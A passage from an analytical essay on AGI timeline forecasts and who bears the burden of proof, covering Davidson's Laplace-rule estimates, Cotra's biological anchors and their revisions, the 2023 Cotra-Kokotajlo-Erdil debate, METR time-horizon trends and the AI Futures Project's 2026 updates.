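
| AGI by the end of | Chance with N = 2 | Evidence needed for an even chance | Chance with N = 300 | Evidence needed for an even chance |
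|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 7% | 14 to 1 | 1.3% | 74 to 1 |
| 2036 | 12% | 7 to 1 | 2.6% | 37 to 1 |
| 2100 | 51% | none | 17% | 5 to 1 |

With N at 300, someone who expects AGI by 2031 needs evidence about fifteen times stronger than someone who expects it this century. Across Davidson's range for N, the evidence needed for 2036 varies from 17 to 1 to 107 to 1. Counting researchers and computing power lowers the burden for these earlier dates, but it remains higher than the burden for the century. Davidson calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, and an even chance would then require evidence of about 21 to 1.

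The gap widens further if AGI requires several separate breakthroughs. Davidson gives an example in which three are still missing in 2020 and progress on one doesn't help predict the others. Under Laplace's rule, which is generous, each has a 20% chance of happening by 2036, and all three together have a 0.8% chance. By 2120, those chances rise to 61% and 22%. Real breakthroughs are unlikely to be so independent, since the same methods have often improved AI at many tasks at once. Still, someone fairly pessimistic about what is missing can think AGI very unlikely within ten years but give it a substantial chance within a century.

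A burden of 37 or even 74 to 1 is heavy but not extraordinary. If a medical test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, a positive result is evidence of 90 to 1, and doctors use results like that every day. But nobody has a comparably reliable test for whether AGI is near. The isolated person in Davidson's example doesn't know that AI can write software or prove theorems, or that it fails at most freelance projects. Forecasters have to use judgment to decide how far such facts should move a forecast.

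Current forecasters have in effect made that judgment. The Institute's experts gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, while the formula with N at 300 gives about 3%, so they are treating what they know about AI as evidence of nearly 8 to 1 in favor. The Metaculus median of November 2030 implies about 90 to 1, although its test is easier to pass than most definitions of AGI. Karnofsky's claim about 2036 needs much weaker evidence, since little more than 2 to 1 is enough to raise even a starting estimate of 4.6% to 10%.

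## Ajeya Cotra on who must make the case for short timelines

Karnofsky's forecasts for 2060 and 2100 relied partly on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who was then his colleague at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR. The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the title of Karnofsky's 2021 essay. Cotra did not use the phrase, but she made a related argument in a written debate in November 2023. She said that when people ask whether AI will reach a milestone within four years, almost any doubt is a reason to expect a longer wait. If she is right, people with very short timelines have more to prove than people with moderate ones. By early 2026 she could no longer find a trend that ruled out a short wait, though she still thought a short wait was unlikely.

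### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, estimates when transformative AI will arrive from the computing power needed to train it. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, about 10²³ for GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time. Cotra estimated how many calculations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and how fast better methods would reduce that number. She also estimated how fast cheaper chips and bigger budgets would raise the number a developer could afford. Her forecast is the year in which a developer could first afford enough calculations to train transformative AI.

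Nobody knew how many calculations transformative AI would need, so Cotra took six estimates from biology, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Calculations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Time for better methods to halve the number |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes between birth and adulthood | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks with quick feedback | 10³¹ | 3 years |
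| Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks with very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| What all animal brains have computed since brains evolved | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

An AI can't learn from a task until it finds out whether it did well. Someone balancing a broom on one hand finds out in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years. If an AI needs about as many examples of slow tasks as of quick ones, slow tasks take vastly more computing power to learn.

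Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into one distribution. Scott Alexander summarized the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra also published a cautious version and an aggressive one. Simon and Vasco report that the cautious version had a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036, while the aggressive version had a median of 2040 and a 45% chance by 2036.

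Karnofsky relied on the model while admitting that it was unrealistic. On his blog, Cold Takes, he wrote that it assumes developers will reach AI by brute-force trial and error, which they almost certainly won't. He expected that if algorithms or training methods, rather than computing power, became the obstacle, developers would have strong incentives and several decades to deal with it.

### Objections from both sides, and a revision

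Yudkowsky thought the method could not work at all. His December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is an imaginary conversation that starts with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had also compared computers with the brain and predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the resources a brain uses are a very poor guide to what a machine with a different design will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when a computer first used 20 watts.

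He also thought 2050 was too late. If the existing methods would take until the 2050s to pay off, he expected researchers to find better ones before then.

In *Biological Anchors External Review*, Lin raised doubts that point to later dates. The AI designs of 2022 might never reach AGI, however much computing power developers gave them. It is also unclear whether repeating evolution's calculations would be enough, because nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a suitable one and is small enough to search. Without such a set, even the largest anchor doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the computing power required.

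After two years, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and AI had progressed faster than she expected. She had also come to think that training on quick tasks might be enough, which she later called the biggest change. In the table of anchors, moving from slow to quick feedback reduces the required computing power at least a thousandfold. She also worried that regulation, the size of the investment needed and the difficulty of turning AI's abilities into economic gains could delay transformative AI.

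The new forecast has an odd shape, with 15 percentage points of probability in the four years after 2036 and only 10 in the whole of the 2040s. Someone who held it and saw no transformative AI by 2040 would then give just a 20% chance of it arriving in the next ten years. This makes some sense if budgets for training AI can grow very quickly only for a while, because success is most likely during that growth.

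### Which inputs were wrong

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He drew on a review by John Crox, who had compared Davidson's 2023 version of the model with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Alexander thinks most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's original.

The main error was in the growth of "effective" computing power, which counts both the number of calculations developers can afford and how well they use them. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters:

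years to wait = log₁₀(computing power needed / computing power available) / log₁₀(yearly growth)

If transformative AI needs 10¹² times the effective computing power available in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in about 12. Cotra's published median was later than both dates because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became large compared with the world economy. She also capped the gains from better methods.

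Most of the error came from her estimate of how quickly better methods would make training more efficient. She expected a gain of about 30% each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Correcting that input alone brings the 22 years down to about 13.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three and a half years, partly because researchers improve most quickly on narrow, well-defined tests, which transformative AI would not resemble. Later research showed that gains come much faster on hard tasks, where plenty of improvements remain, than on easy ones. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch's figures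 gives AGI in 2030.

Alexander sees this as a partial success, since Cotra was right that AI would improve with computing power and that people could measure the improvement. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects even that. Multiplying several rough guesses works only if each one is roughly right, because some of the errors then cancel out. Five guesses each wrong by a factor of two, for example, typically give an answer wrong by a factor of about five. But some of Cotra's guesses may have had no connection with AI. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for over 90% of the calculations in her evolution anchor.

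Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the predicted date. His critic imagines an economist whose growth forecast allows for both the return of Christ and a visit from helpful aliens. Even if these possibilities cancel out, a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's blog, found a similar problem in a more central part of the model. According to his account in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Cotra judged the AI methods of 2020 to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain by comparing other inventions with their natural equivalents, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, although AI methods change enormously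 over that period.

These are good reasons to distrust the model's dates, including the corrected date of 2030, but not to expect AGI later than the model predicted. Alexander complains that many people treated the model's flaws as a reason to relax, even though the largest flaw had made the date about twenty years too late.

### Four years, 13 years and 40 years

In November 2023 Cotra debated timelines with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. Oliver Habryka moderated their three-hour written conversation, *AI Timelines*. The main question was when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time, whether or not employers had made the switch. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

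Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed on most of how AGI would arrive. Both expected developers to build the crucial systems out of language models, and both thought AI able to do the work of AI researchers would speed up everything else. Kokotajlo estimated that a remote AI engineer working at ten times human speed would make his own team at OpenAI about ten times faster. Cotra thought a system that looked capable of an engineer's work would at first provide a much smaller speedup, because people would have to integrate it into their work and fix its faults.

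She had several specific doubts. Language models were poor at learning new things from a few examples. When GPT-3 was shown some English sentences with French translations and then translated another, it had already learned both languages in training, and the examples only indicated that the task was translation. Human brains evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah but can also run companies, and AI had nothing like that breadth. It also behaved erratically when given strange or hostile inputs. Useful products had come more slowly than she had expected, and those of 2023 were at about the level she had once imagined for 2021.

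Cotra didn't think any of these problems would prevent transformative AI. She thought developers could make up for weak general learning by training AI directly on the tasks that mattered, such as AI research. But each might require larger models or more years of tinkering.

She still gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all remote work within three or four years. In that period, companies could keep raising spending on a single training run until it reached tens of billions of dollars. After that, progress would slow because they would need new data centres, chip factories and equipment to fill them. Her median was 13 years, so half the probability up to that point fell in roughly the first four.

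Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think models based on computing power had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he said, he would have agreed with Cotra about remote work. If the models were wrong, he could see no other clear route to AGI, so he based his forecast on the long waits typical of technologies that seem possible but that nobody has a plan for. He gave a one in three chance that remote work would take more than 75 years to automate, and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175.

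Erdil had described a world in which AI in 2030 was useful but unreliable, and engineers then gradually removed its faults. Kokotajlo asked why removing them would take another 30 years rather than 3 or 300. Erdil replied that 300 seemed too long, given how much computing power would grow, but that his median was essentially the betting odds he would accept on intuition. His answer shows that a long timeline can rest on as little explicit argument as a short one.

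### Why doubt favours a wait of more than four years

Cotra accepted Kokotajlo's point that developers could find ways around AI's erratic behaviour, but she didn't think the trend made it obvious that they would do so within four years. She said that whenever the question is whether something will take four years or longer, uncertainty about any one obstacle pushes the answer towards longer, and there is "little room for it to push in the other direction."

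The argument works well against a forecast that depends on everything going smoothly. Suppose AI would master remote work in three years if nothing went wrong, and three independent problems each have a 25% chance of causing a delay. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.75³, or 42%.

| Delay from each problem | Chance within 4 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 42% | 100% |
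| 10 years | 42% | 84% |
| 20 years | 42% | 42% |

Without the problems, every figure in the table would be 100%. Even a short delay is enough to miss a date four years away, so the length of the delay doesn't affect the four-year forecast, though it greatly affects the twenty-year one.

Another participant asked Cotra why her argument shouldn't also apply to 20 years. She replied that it wouldn't be "insane" to think it did, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes happening over 20 years than over 4.

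Her reply gives a reason to start with a higher probability for the longer period, but it has two weaknesses. First, any change that fits into four years also fits into twenty, so the longer period was bound to have more examples. Her argument depends on how many more, and she gave no count. Second, the debate was about when AI *could* do remote work, which might depend on a few companies and their suppliers, while a society can take decades to adopt something that one laboratory built in two years.

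Cotra had told Kokotajlo that his timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil thought the same criticism applied to the gap between her timeline and his own. In the table above, Cotra's position resembles the rows with shorter delays, and Erdil's resembles the row with delays of 20 years.

Kokotajlo answered that Hofstadter's law describes a mistake people make when they imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong, and that it doesn't apply to extending a trend. Nobody, he argued, halves the slope of a steady fall in solar power prices to be safe. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, and had already allowed for delays by roughly doubling the wait, which gave him 2027. He said he might add a few more years, but not fifteen.

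Cotra's argument also depends on where a forecaster starts. Doubt can mean a list of things that might cause delay, as in the table, or simply less confidence in one's best guess. Less confidence can push either way. For a timeline with median m and a bell-shaped spread σ on a logarithmic scale, the chance of arrival within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a median of 2 years, doubling σ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of arrival within 4 years from 76% to 64%. With Cotra's median of 13 years, the same increase in uncertainty *raises* that chance from 12% to 28%. So a person who expects AGI in about 13 years, and then decides that nobody really knows, should take the next four years more seriously than before.

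Cotra's point holds against her opponent in the debate, whose median was four years, provided his estimate didn't already allow for the problems she listed. It doesn't justify a general rule that people who are uncertain should expect a long wait. Her own writing from earlier that year weighs against such a rule. In Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), she and the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that most experts had underestimated language models and would probably do so again. She asked researchers to put their predictions on record, because badly underestimating the next few years could be very risky.

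### How much evidence separated them

Cotra doubted that she and Kokotajlo could settle their disagreement by argument. He gave a 50% chance to AI mastering remote work within about four years, and she gave 25%. She remarked that he seemed to think she needed stronger evidence to justify 25% than 50%. But she considered the gap worth only about one "bit" of evidence, an amount that is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. Her odds were 1 to 3 and his were 1 to 1, so evidence favoring one side by 3 to 1 would move the other person to that side's position.

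Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which AI advances quickly to superintelligence in late 2026. Each of them then gave their probability of AGI by 2027 if events followed the scenario up to a certain point.

| If the scenario came true as far as... | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
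| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some new games well at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: an assistant that steadily learns new jobs and doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI doing its laboratory's research, with people watching | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would have treated the same two years of progress as evidence of similar strength, though their probabilities for late 2025 differ widely, at 90%, 75% and 30%. Dividing each person's odds at that point by their odds at the start gives about 9 to 1 for Kokotajlo, 12 to 1 for Cotra and 7 to 1 for Erdil. Most of their disagreement came from the probabilities they started with, which are the proper subject of a dispute about the burden of proof.

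The stages were vague, and the participants gave their numbers quickly. Erdil jumped to 95% because he read the last stage as AI running the whole laboratory. He said he would have given a far lower number if AI had automated only the research.

### Shorter timelines, with a missing product

Around the start of 2025, Cotra wrote in a comment on the debate that her timelines had become substantially shorter and were now close to those of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt placed himself at about seven years, midway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's on a logarithmic scale. AI had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected at programming tasks that take people a few hours. Erdil also shortened his median, from 40 years to 30, while Kokotajlo stayed at 2027.

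Cotra had also wrongly expected that by then she would be using an AI product to book flights and do simple shopping, and that it would appear before AI could manage hour-long programming tasks. Many people assume that an extremely powerful technology must first become slightly useful to them and then very useful, so they saw the lack of a working assistant in 2024 as strong evidence against superintelligence by 2027. Kokotajlo gave it almost no weight, and Cotra put herself in between. She said her timeline would have matched his if the assistants had arrived too. Her 2025 debate with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, considers another possible reason for delay, which is that AI products may improve only as fast as failures turn up in real-world use.

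Cotra has also tried to explain why years of discussion haven't brought the two sides together. In an interview on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she said each side starts from a simple reading of economic history. People who expect slow change rely on the last 150 years of steady growth of about 2% a year, while people who expect fast change rely on the much longer acceleration in growth that Karnofsky also pointed to.

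Each side also has what she calls an "error theory" to explain why the other side keeps getting it wrong. Those who expect slow change say that people have always predicted a revolution, and could have made the same case for television. This lets them dismiss a detailed argument without finding a mistake in it. Those who expect fast change say that their opponents always assume some bottleneck will appear, but that the specific ones they name turn out to be too weak to hold growth at 2%, or even 10%. Cotra admits that she leans towards this side and may not describe the other fairly. If she is right about the error theories, each side thinks the burden of proof lies with the other, and more argument of the same kind is unlikely to change either side's mind.

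### Cotra's position in early 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She would consider this milestone reached if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff on 31 December and its progress on relevant tests would slow by less than 25%. She thought that if the company fired them at the time of writing, progress would more or less stop. In the same post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by the end of the year. She thought the most likely outcome was "nothing too crazy".

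A month later she revised one of her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and she had expected it to reach 24 hours by December. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

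She also gave a reason why the trend might stop being a useful limit. Teams routinely divide projects that take months, even though nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among five people. If large projects are mostly bundles of smaller ones, AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubted this would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written plans don't capture, but she thought it might work for a surprisingly large share of software.

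Before these results, a sceptic could calculate that if AI can do five-hour tasks and the horizon doubles twice a year, it needs five doublings, or two and a half years, to reach a month's work of 160 hours. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and has to reach only 80, it takes less than a year and a half, and less still if the doublings have sped up. Cotra concluded that "for the first time" she could see no solid trend that showed automation wouldn't come soon.

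Her forecasts since 2020 have used different milestones, so the table gives only a rough picture of how far she has moved.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Chance of an early arrival | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 | 10% by 2031 | 1% |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | 15% by 2030 | 2% |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | about 2036 | 25% within 3–4 years | 7–9% |
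| January 2026 | AI better than the top experts in every field | early 2030s (from the interview) | 5% in 2026 | 5% |
| January and February 2026 | Full automation of AI research | none given | 10% in 2026 | 10% |

The February results barely changed Cotra's 10% estimate for the year. Other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, had told her it seemed high, but the new results made it feel about right again. She still thought AI was worse than human researchers at judgment and creativity, and that full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

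Cotra therefore did not shift the burden of proof for 2026. One of her arguments against automation no longer held, but she had no strong new argument for it, and she still put the odds at 9 to 1 against. Her doubts from 2023 also still apply to so short a period, because one persistent weakness in research judgment would be enough to delay automation past 2026.

The change matters more for forecasts of three to five years. Extending the line on METR's graph no longer rules out automation over that period, so anyone who rules it out needs another reason, such as evidence that research judgment improves much more slowly than coding. Cotra gave no probability for those years and did not say that sceptics now have more to prove than anyone else.

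## The view that current trends put the burden on those who expect a slowdown

Cotra said only that no solid trend ruled out early automation. A bolder argument is that the current trend should be the default forecast. The length of the tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially for about seven years, so on this view anyone who expects the growth to slow should explain what will slow it.

### Moore's law in 1995

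Two commenters on the forum LessWrong debated this argument using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. One imagined someone in 1995 predicting that the doubling would continue. This commenter wrote that the prediction is confident in a sense, but that the person who expects the trend to break has more to prove. The commenter then softened the claim, saying that perhaps it just isn't clear what the prior should be or where the burden lies.

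The other replied that physics shows roughly where Moore's law must end, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, and that it would have been silly to expect the line to keep going up forever. That is true, but chips in 1995 were still far from the atomic limit, and a forecast of ten more years of doubling would have been right. Knowing that a trend must end someday is little help in predicting whether it will end next year.

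Laplace's rule, which Davidson applied to years of failure in AI research, also gives a rough value for the age of a trend. If a trend has held for n years, the chance that it holds for m more is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

METR's measurements of task length start with models from 2019. After seven years without a break in the trend, Laplace's rule of succession gives it an 89% chance of lasting one more year and a 50% chance of lasting eight more. Growth has been faster since 2024, and the rule gives that shorter trend an 80% chance of lasting one more year and a 50% chance of lasting four more. By this estimate, the trend is a good default for forecasting 2027 but a poor one for forecasting 2040.

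The second commenter also objected to how people came to expect AGI so soon. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AGI is more than 15 years away, and five years later gives a 50% chance that it will arrive within ten. Both forecasts concern the same date, but the odds of AGI arriving before it have risen from 1:4 to 1:1. The person must therefore have seen evidence that favors the earlier arrival by at least 4:1, and should be able to point to it. The first commenter cited METR's results as evidence that AI agents can already do almost all the mental work that people spend their time on, or are a few doublings away from it. The second asked why those results would mean that researchers have the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery.

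### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. A five-hour horizon therefore means that the AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours, though the AI itself may finish or fail in minutes.

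The hardest part of measuring time horizons is timing people on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The best model in that release, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

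METR also published the doubling time of the horizon on its older set of 170 tasks and on the new set.

| Models released | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (using older estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Errors in the human completion times seem to affect it less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and for guesswork about tasks that no human had completed, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor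 of 2.3. METR may also have used stronger engineers to time the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too, but the public data don't allow a test of this.

A deeper problem is that each doubling may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so the rapid growth in that period probably somewhat overstates how much they improved. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI was close to regular.

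By the autumn of 2026 the best models could do nearly everything in the January set, and METR added harder tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

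### From 27 hours to a month of work

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. The time for the horizon to grow from 27 hours to 167 is

3.6 × log₂(167 / 27) = 3.6 × 2.6 = 9.5 months

which gives early September 2027. The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, that METR has the human times about right, and that succeeding half the time is good enough. Each of these assumptions might be wrong.

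| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 9 | September 2027 |
| True horizons are 2.3 times shorter | 3.8 | 14 | January 2028 |
| AI must succeed 80% of the time | 5.0 | 18 | mid-2028 |
| Doubling time returns to seven months | 2.6 | 18 | mid-2028 |
| All three | 6.2 | 44 | mid-2030 |

The row for 80% success starts from about five hours because Ryan Greenblatt, extrapolating METR's data, paired a 16-hour horizon at 50% with a 3-hour horizon at 80%. Making all three corrections still gives a date within four years. Exponential growth quickly makes up for measurement errors, so a sceptic has to do more than point out that METR's numbers are rough.

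The calculation also assumes that a doubling from 80 hours to 160 is no harder for AI than a doubling from 8 to 16, but nobody has the data to check this for tasks that long. It further assumes that checkable tasks represent real work. Naam (2026) disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating that horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work. Even an AI that completes half of all month-long software tasks would not be AGI by most definitions.

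There is also a reason to expect the doubling time to lengthen. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives a reward for success. Developers at first devoted little computing power to this, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. They can't do so once it takes up a sizeable share of the total, and the post therefore predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Those who argue from trends ask sceptics for this kind of explanation. However, it doesn't lead to long timelines, since the same post gives a median of three years to AGI.

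The argument also depends on which trend counts as the default. In early 2024 the obvious choice was a doubling every seven months, and by the same reasoning the burden would have been on anyone who expected faster growth. Growth then sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, mostly in programming and mathematics. Todd's March 2025 projections of the trend to the end of 2026 turned out too low. Someone who treated the trend as the default in those years would have been right about the direction of progress but missed the acceleration.

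### The AI Futures Project's model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published a model in which AI speeds up its own development, so progress does not follow a steady trend. The model's first milestone is the "automated coder", reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Like Cotra's biological anchors, the model tracks effective computing power, which grows with the supply of chips, the number of researchers and the help they get from AI. The original version used METR's data to link effective computing power to a time horizon, and each forecaster guessed how long a horizon an automated coder would need. As AI improves, it does more of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both speed up research, which raises effective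 computing power sooner, and the cycle repeats. The program runs this simulation many times with values drawn from each forecaster's ranges, and the forecasters adjust the results for whatever they think the model leaves out.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
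| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gives two main reasons for the change in April. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, following METR's data. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. That removes about one and a half doublings, or six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of the change came from his judgment about the horizon required.

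By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it isn't clear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

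5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

This gives May 2028, close to his April date. But the present uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study suggested 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low. Starting from 4 moves the date to September 2027, and 1.2 moves it to May 2029.

METR has begun to replace such self-reports with experiments. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compares two AI models on one easily scored task, so it can't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

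### Why the forecasts moved to 2027

The November change was much larger than it looks in the table, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. To meet it, the AI must be good enough that the company would prefer it alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

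Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change, the company's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined index of tests before October 2025 and about 29 a year after that. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed 80% of the extra speed to AI. Counting only that share, progress was about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

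The most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues attributed the mismatch mostly to errors in the model rather than in the measurement. They kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The date was later when they also required the simulations to match a lower estimate for May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

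Outsiders can't easily judge whether the group should have doubted the measurement more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's estimate of the speed-up also ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests are.

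Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the measurement but draws a more limited conclusion. He sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. This would require better AI to supply much more research labour, the extra labour to produce more research despite a limited supply of chips, and the extra research to produce better AI.

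Davidson thinks the report shows that better AI adds far more labour than he had believed. It also counts against a view he has seen economists defend, that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But a shortage of chips could still slow research later. The new figure fits the square-root formula, under which progress is proportional to √L × √K, where L is labour and K is chips. With the same chips, a speed-up of 1.7 needs about three times as much labour, which AI may already be supplying, while a tenfold speed-up would take a hundred times as much.

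A forecaster who relies on this feedback can't also treat their forecast as the default. If the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a departure from the trend, it falls on people who expect a sharp acceleration as well as those who expect a slowdown.

### Laboratory founders, and Greenblatt's 6%

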